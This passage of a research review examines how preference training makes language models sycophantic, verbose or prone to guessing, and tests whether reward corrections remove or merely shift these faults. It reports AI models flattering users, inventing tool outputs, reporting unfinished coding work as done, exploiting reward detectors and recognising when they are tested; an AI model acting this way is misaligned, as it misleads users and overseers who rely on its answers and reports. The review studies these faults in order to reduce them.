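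The experiments conflict less than they seem to once we look at what each flattering assistant was up against:

| Flattering version compared with | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A disapproving version | Cheng and colleagues | Higher quality, trust and intended reuse |
| A neutral and a challenging version | Ibrahim and colleagues | 54.6% chose the flattering version |
| A version told to put accuracy first | Naveed and Fain | Higher respect and satisfaction |
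| An ordinary assistant | Naveed and Fain | No significant difference |
| An ordinary assistant | Conlon and Schwardmann | Slightly less useful and enjoyable |

People seem to dislike assistants that agree much less than usual, but they don't ask for more agreement than usual. One reason could be that developers have already matched their models to users' tastes, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest. Ratings would then keep sycophancy near its present level instead of raising it further. But people may also judge an assistant by what they are used to, so their tastes could change if assistants became franker.

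### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The clearest sign outside the laboratory that some people want an agreeable assistant is how users reacted when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI had rolled back a flattering update to GPT-4o that April. Users protested the model's removal under the hashtag #Keep4o. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, they valued its conversational tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency. OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers.

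On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. The #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that some people were trying to recreate the model themselves, in the *Fortune* article *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

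The number of people who felt this way is hard to estimate. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers, who had to select it in place of the default. Even 0.1% of several hundred million users would be several hundred thousand people. But the people who post under a protest hashtag are likely to be the most attached to the model.

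The protests also don't show that people wanted GPT-4o to agree with them. *AI model shutdowns prompt emotional responses and user protests* reports that, of 1,482 #Keep4o posts analyzed, about 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% mentioned relying on it for work. Some users found GPT-5 colder or less creative. A model could be as warm as GPT-4o and still tell users when they are wrong, and we can't tell from the protests whether GPT-4o's admirers would have accepted such a model.

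### Why longer answers win votes

On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models based on user votes, longer and more heavily formatted answers have an advantage. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the ranking, introduced "style control" to separate this advantage from model quality. It works much like the length adjustment that Dubois and colleagues made to AlpacaEval, but it applies to people's votes and accounts for the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists as well as length.

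When the team controlled for length and formatting, the models' ranking changed. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Arena still uses style control. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another ranking based on user votes, which adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

The adjustment shows that votes depend on style, but not why. Some longer answers contain something useful, and style control may remove credit they deserve. Other votes may come from mistaking length for accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely the answers were to be right. People generally overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were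 no more accurate. Explanations that expressed the model's uncertainty helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Someone who votes for a padded answer because it seems more likely to be correct wants accuracy but misjudges which answer has it, and may not want the padding at all. Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence, not preference, so this is only a plausible explanation of the votes. One could test it by telling voters which answers were correct and letting them vote again. If the advantage of long answers shrank, part of it came from mistaken trust. Voters also differ from many users because they only have to judge two answers, while someone who needs one fact for a task has to find it in the text.

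### Ratings, reflection and paternalism

Critics of preference training argue that ratings capture only the choice of the moment. A user gives a thumbs-up seconds after reading the advice, before trying it. What people say they want often differs from what they choose. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness most often as a value they wanted from AI. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they wanted when seeking advice, they valued emotional support much more from friends and family than from an AI. Yet when choosing between three versions, most people picked the one that made them feel understood.

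Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used the flattering version kept rating their conversations as more helpful than the neutral group did. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, and the team had chosen topics on which uncritical support could do harm. Still, it suggests that people can rate an assistant highly for weeks without noticing that it isn't serving their interests. Participants never saw what another version would have told them, so longer use gave them little more to reflect on.

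The usual reply is that overriding people's preferences is paternalistic, because a developer who trains a model against its users' ratings puts its own view of what is good for them ahead of theirs. Adults may want comfort from a chatbot, as they do from a friend, and know that it is one-sided. The researchers' measures of harm also involve value judgments. Cheng and colleagues treat being less willing to apologize as a harm, but someone who has just left a controlling partner may be better off not apologizing.

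This reply is convincing for tone and requests for support, but much weaker when the user asks for a fact or an assessment. Someone who asks whether a business plan will work wants an answer, and false praise disregards that request. The reply also depends on people knowing what they are getting. In the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 7% of participants with the flattering version spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% with the disapproving one.

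A person's own judgment after reflection is the hardest standard to dismiss as paternalistic, but none of these experiments measured it directly. Researchers could return to the same people some weeks later, show them both answers, and ask which they would rather have received, given what happened next. If most switched to the franker answer, flattery would be a mismatch by their own standards. If most still preferred the flattering one, critics could object only that it was against people's interests, and would have to explain why that objection isn't paternalistic.

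### Whether users or developers are responsible

Cheng and colleagues put the responsibility mainly on developers. They argue that companies train models for users' immediate satisfaction and have little reason to reduce flattery, which brings users back. They doubt the market will solve the problem and suggest that regulators require tests for sycophancy before release.

Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that competition is making models more sycophantic. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy since 2024. Users also slightly disliked extra flattery. These findings don't show that competition will reduce sycophancy, since all 102 models raised more points in favor of the user's leaning than against it.

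Users also have some influence. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that people actively push assistants towards validation, and conclude from their own experiment that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough. But the three versions in that experiment were unlabelled. People might choose differently if one were labelled "takes your side whatever you did", and those who still chose it would be more responsible for the result.

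Without such labels, developers bear most of the responsibility, because they choose the training signal and the default and can compare versions that users never see. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 shows that a company can withdraw a model that does well in user trials, and the #Keep4o protests show that some users will resent losing a model they like.

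## Whether changing the training signal removes the faults or moves them

If a training signal causes a fault, correcting the signal should reduce it. Several teams have tried this, some by changing the training examples and others by changing the reward. Most reduced the fault they targeted, but few checked whether another fault got worse.

### Examples that separate opinion from truth

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, suspected that instruction tuning had made Google's PaLM models more sycophantic because its examples did not teach them to distinguish a user's opinions from their instructions. To correct this, they generated examples in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the right answer.

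Each example starts from a labeled item in one of 17 public datasets. If a dataset labels the sentence "this movie is great" as positive, a program turns it into a true claim (the sentence is positive) or a false one (it is not). The program then invents a professor who agrees or disagrees with the claim, and the model must say whether it agrees with the claim. Since the professor's opinion is unrelated to the truth, the loss is lowest when the model ignores that opinion.

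This works only if the model can tell whether the claim is true. If it can't, the right answer looks random, and the model learns to side with the user at random. The team therefore asked each model about the claims without including an opinion, and removed the claims it got wrong. Knowledge-aligned fine-tuning also relies on the idea that an example teaches something different to a model that lacks the fact.

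After this extra tuning, the models sided with the user 4.7 to 10.0 percentage points less often on the opinion questions by Perez and colleagues. The team also tested obviously false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. The three larger models rejected nearly all of these when no one endorsed them, but tended to accept them when a professor of mathematics did. The extra tuning almost eliminated this error. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, got worse and accepted every false sum.

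The improvement may also be narrow. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) report in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* that sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on the questions about language research but not on those about philosophy and politics. A 20-point drop on one of three sets would average about 7 points across all three, which fits the overall results. The sums also resembled the training examples, since both introduced a professor, stated an opinion and offered the choices "Agree" and "Disagree". Success on the sums doesn't show that the tuning would help when a user disputes an answer or asks for advice about a quarrel.

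### A penalty on agreement

Developers can also correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest correction that stops preference training from making a model more sycophantic. In their theory, agreement increases when $M_1$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers, is greater than $M_0$, its average over correcting answers. Subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies $M_1$ by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. The two averages are then equal when

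$$\lambda = \beta \log\frac{M_1}{M_0}$$

If $M_1$ is already smaller than $M_0$, no penalty is needed. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, this correction gives the one closest to the result of ordinary preference training.

In the Sydney example with $\beta = 0.25$, $M_1$ is about 17 times $M_0$, so the penalty is 0.71:

| Policy (invented numbers) | Short correction | Padded correction | Agreeing answer |
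|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After preference training | 7% | 27% | 66% |
| After preference training with the penalty | 19% | 71% | 10% |

The penalty prevents the rise in agreement, but most of the probability it takes from agreement goes to the padded correction. The padded and short corrections both become about 2.6 times as likely as without the penalty, so the ratio between them stays the same. Users would still see far more padded answers, because the reward still includes the raters' preference for length.

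The penalty also leaves the original 10% of agreement in place, and it requires a program to detect agreement with a false belief during training. Shapira and colleagues warn that any detector will make mistakes and that training may exploit them. They did not test the penalty in training.

Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a simpler version. They trained a probe to recognize sycophancy from a reward model's activations, then subtracted a fixed multiple of the probe's score from the reward. For each of 300 poems, they drew up to 32 pieces of feedback from a language model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of draws grew, the feedback selected with the ordinary reward depended more on whether the user liked the poem, while the feedback selected with the corrected reward depended on it less. They measured only sycophancy, so the experiment does not show whether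 the selected feedback was still any good.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A right-or-wrong reward gives a lucky guess the same credit as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence $q$, between 0 and 1, after each answer. Let $a$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is then

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

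The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of forecasts. Suppose a model answers that Australia's parliament moved to Canberra in 1927, and this answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.6, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, an average of 0.36. If it claims to be certain, it earns 1 or −1, an average of only 0.2. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

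$$p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term disappears only when the stated confidence equals $p$, so accurate confidence earns the highest reward. The first term grows with $p$, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the reward scored confidence alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer, such as 1066, with a confidence of 0. Under the combined reward, that answer earns 0, while an honest attempt averages 0.36. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score, the honest attempt would average −0.07, so the deliberately wrong answer would earn more.

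Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen base model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The table compares results on HotpotQA and six other question sets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

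| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Scoring confidence lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. On the other datasets, the error was less than half as large as with ordinary training but still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

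The method also made responses longer. On HotpotQA, they averaged 249 tokens, including the reasoning, compared with 92 for the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards, because the new model also analyzed its own uncertainty. When it was told to skip that analysis, its responses averaged 113 tokens and its calibration error rose only to 0.09. In a version trained on mathematics, a short round of instruction tuning beforehand gave the best calibration but reduced accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for right-or-wrong rewards.

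A model trained this way still guesses, but it states its confidence in each guess. A reader who sees "1927, confidence 5%" can tell that the answer is unreliable, and an application could replace it with "I don't know". If the application hides the confidence, the user sees the same guess as before. *RL-ARC* (2026), a later method for reasoning models, also combines a reward for correctness with the Brier score.

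### Scoring abstention separately

A developer can instead teach the model to withhold doubtful answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave the model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. As on a test scored this way, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more likely right than wrong.

The team used GRPO. When wrong answers outnumber right ones in a group, the average reward is below zero, so training makes abstention more likely. For comparison, they trained the same model with a right-or-wrong reward, which gave −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions. In a group with no right answers, that reward can't favor abstaining over making something up.

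The table shows results for Llama 3.1 Instruct with 8 billion parameters, answering without access to documents. The results are averaged over four sets of factual questions, and the training questions came from one of those sets.

| Further training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Instruction tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
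| Separate score for abstention | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Unlike the study by Shi and colleagues, this comparison isolates the effect of the reward, which is all that differs between the last two rows. Scoring abstention separately lowered the share of right answers by 5.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 42.8 points. This is good evidence that right-or-wrong scoring in training causes models to guess, and that changing the scoring can largely undo this.

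The model also learned, to some extent, when to abstain. It abstained on 84.5% of a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, while the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered nearly all of them wrongly. On school mathematics problems, which were not in its training, the first model abstained only 2.7% of the time and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before. Another model, fine-tuned with "I don't know" as the example answer to every question it had missed in all 256 attempts, abstained on 91.3% of the mathematics problems. The contrast fits Schulman's suggestion that developers should use reinforcement learning to teach a model when to express doubt.

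The right score for abstaining depends on how serious errors are. With scores of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for an abstention, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when confidence is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. When the team tried all three on one set of questions, this time with documents, the model abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of them. Raising the score from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by 3.6 percentage points and right answers by 6.1. The trade-off also varies by model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a score of 0 abstained on more than two thirds of the questions in the four sets without documents, and its right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

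### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that correcting a reward for one fault can redirect training towards another. Their main experiment used Llama 3.2 Instruct, with 3 billion parameters, and a public reward model. They trained it with GRPO on general requests and subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens of an answer. They repeated the training four times for each of three values of $\lambda$, then tested the models on new questions:

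| Measure | Before RLHF | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on trivia | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
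| Right answers changed to wrong when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But at $\lambda = 8$ the model got far fewer trivia questions right and stated slightly more confidence in its answers, and its confidence scores were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. RLHF without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. Capitulation did not clearly change.

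Calling the model "overconfident" is accurate but a little misleading, because its accuracy fell much more than its confidence rose. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that hedging links length and confidence. Fein and colleagues found that reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, and a length penalty lowers the score further because hedges add words. Training on both therefore discourages phrases like "I'm not sure, but" in two ways. This could explain the rise in confidence, but removing a hedge doesn't turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the loss of accuracy needs another explanation. The steady multiple-choice results suggest that the model had not simply lost its knowledge. Some of the "wrong" answers may have been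 refusals, which Lamparth's team did not count separately. The team also did not directly test whether the reward caused the change in confidence.

Length may also be linked to sycophancy. The team examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit users whom the community had judged at fault. Responses that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A developer who penalizes length might therefore favor endorsement without intending to, although the experiment with Llama showed no clear sign of this.

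### Why fixed test answers cannot reveal the shift

Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, for example by counting how often it scores the better of two answers higher. But a language model trained on the corrected reward produces answers that aren't in the collection. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed answers alone can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

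Their proof uses a simple case. Each answer has a length, a level of confidence and a quality, which vary among the starting model's answers according to bell curves. The faulty reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length from it. By the closed-form solution of the RLHF objective, the correction changes the average quality of the trained model's answers by

$$\Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{quality})}{\beta}$$

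The covariance is positive if the starting model's longer answers tend to be better and negative if they tend to be worse. With $\beta = 1$, a covariance of 0.5 means the correction lowers quality by 0.5, and a covariance of −0.5 means it raises quality by 0.5. The same formula, with confidence in place of quality, gives the change in confidence. A developer could apply the same corrected reward to two starting models and improve one while harming the other. The fixed test answers would give the same result both times because they contain no information about how either model writes.

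Tests based on rankings also don't measure the size of the rewards. Suppose a correction only halves every reward in the Sydney example. The rankings stay the same, but at $\beta = 0.25$ the trained model agrees with the user 34% of the time instead of 66%. A developer might think the correction removed a bias when it had only weakened the optimization.

To detect whether a correction has moved the faults, testers have to compare a model's answers under the original and corrected rewards, checking accuracy and faults the correction did not target. They can briefly train one copy of the model on each reward, or use each reward to select from many sampled answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two starting models of different origins. A good result applies only to the faults that the testers measured.

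The team re-examined a published correction for length by selecting from 64 answers to each prompt. The correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04, but among answers to the same prompt, which are what selection compares, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. After the correction, all four newer reward models favored shorter answers on general instructions. With one of them, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

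An earlier correction by Fein and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the later one, did better. It weakened the link between reward and length among answers to the same prompt for all five reward models on general instructions, and an automatic judge preferred the newly selected answers for four of them. So testing on newly selected answers can also identify corrections that mostly work.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published remedies and found too little reported evidence on any of them to rule out a shift to another fault. There was evidence that quality fell for five of them in at least one setting. Twelve others improved the answers of trained models or the answers selected from them, but too little was reported about other faults. The remaining 13, including Papadatos and Freedman's penalty, had no suitable measure of overall quality.

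The remedies are therefore unproven rather than failed. The standard is also strict, because the formal definition counts any change in another unwanted feature, even a decrease, as a shift. A length penalty that also reduced flattery would not qualify as a clean success.

### How far one small model supports the general claim

The Llama experiment shows that a correction can reduce one fault and worsen another, but not how often this happens, because it used one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts. At $\lambda = 8$, accuracy on trivia was 41%, but with four runs the uncertainty is wide, from 29% to 52%. At $\lambda = 4$, the changes in accuracy and confidence could be due to chance.

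Two other methods, the corrected GRPO of Liu and colleagues and the balanced Stack Exchange comparisons of Singhal and colleagues, shortened answers with no apparent loss of quality. Both removed a source of bias from the training signal, whereas the length penalty penalized every word, useful or not. Removing a bias may be safer than adding a penalty, though there are too few cases to be sure. Recall Rewrite also shows that better examples can introduce new faults, such as refusing to write poems.

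A fuller test would train models of several sizes under each of three corrections: the length penalty alone, the length penalty with an added reward for correct answers, and an equally large penalty on something harmless, such as semicolons. If accuracy also fell under the third correction, the cause would be disrupted training rather than a link between length and confidence. If the reward for correct answers prevented the fall, developers could avoid the problem by scoring accuracy directly whenever they penalize length.

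### What figures for recent models can show

AI companies change many parts of training at once, so scores for their released models are much weaker evidence about causes. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* summarizes OpenAI's results for that model on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks from inside the company. GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for severe misbehavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it reported unfinished work as done much less often. Such false reports are hallucinations in the sense used here, and they can do more damage than a wrong date. The comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from a new reward, better data or greater ability to finish the work.

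OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as revised on September 9, cautions that the absence of observed failures in the model's alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. It advises reading the results together with the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring, and evidence that the model can recognize when it is being tested.

More detailed figures are available for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, compares it with the best earlier Claude model on each measure:

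| Measure (higher is better) | Best earlier model | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on 100Q-Hard | about 41% (Opus 4.6) | 60.1% |
| Right answers on SimpleQA Verified | about 46% (Opus 4.6) | 70.2% |
| Honesty about false premises | 76.0% (Opus 4.6) | 80.0% |
| Honesty under pressure | 95.4% (Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5) | 95.4% |
| Honesty about missing tools or abilities | 61.8% (Haiku 4.5) | 84.8% |
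| Honesty about missing context | 80.8% (Sonnet 4.6) | 93.8% |

The first two rows measure knowledge, not hallucination. On SimpleQA Verified, the new model failed to answer 29.8% of the questions correctly, but that figure doesn't separate wrong answers from questions it declined to answer. The next two rows are closer to measuring sycophancy, since they test whether the model stays honest when a question assumes something false or the user applies pressure. The first of these scores rose by only 4 points and the second didn't rise, although it had little room to improve. The knowledge scores rose much more, which suggests that a model can learn many more facts without becoming much more willing to correct a user.

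The last two rows are the most direct evidence of less fabrication. Earlier models often invented the output of tools they didn't have, whereas Claude Mythos Preview stated that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. To link that improvement to the training signal, Anthropic would have to publish the same scores for checkpoints before and after the relevant change. The average answer length at each checkpoint would also show whether answers grew longer as fabrication fell.
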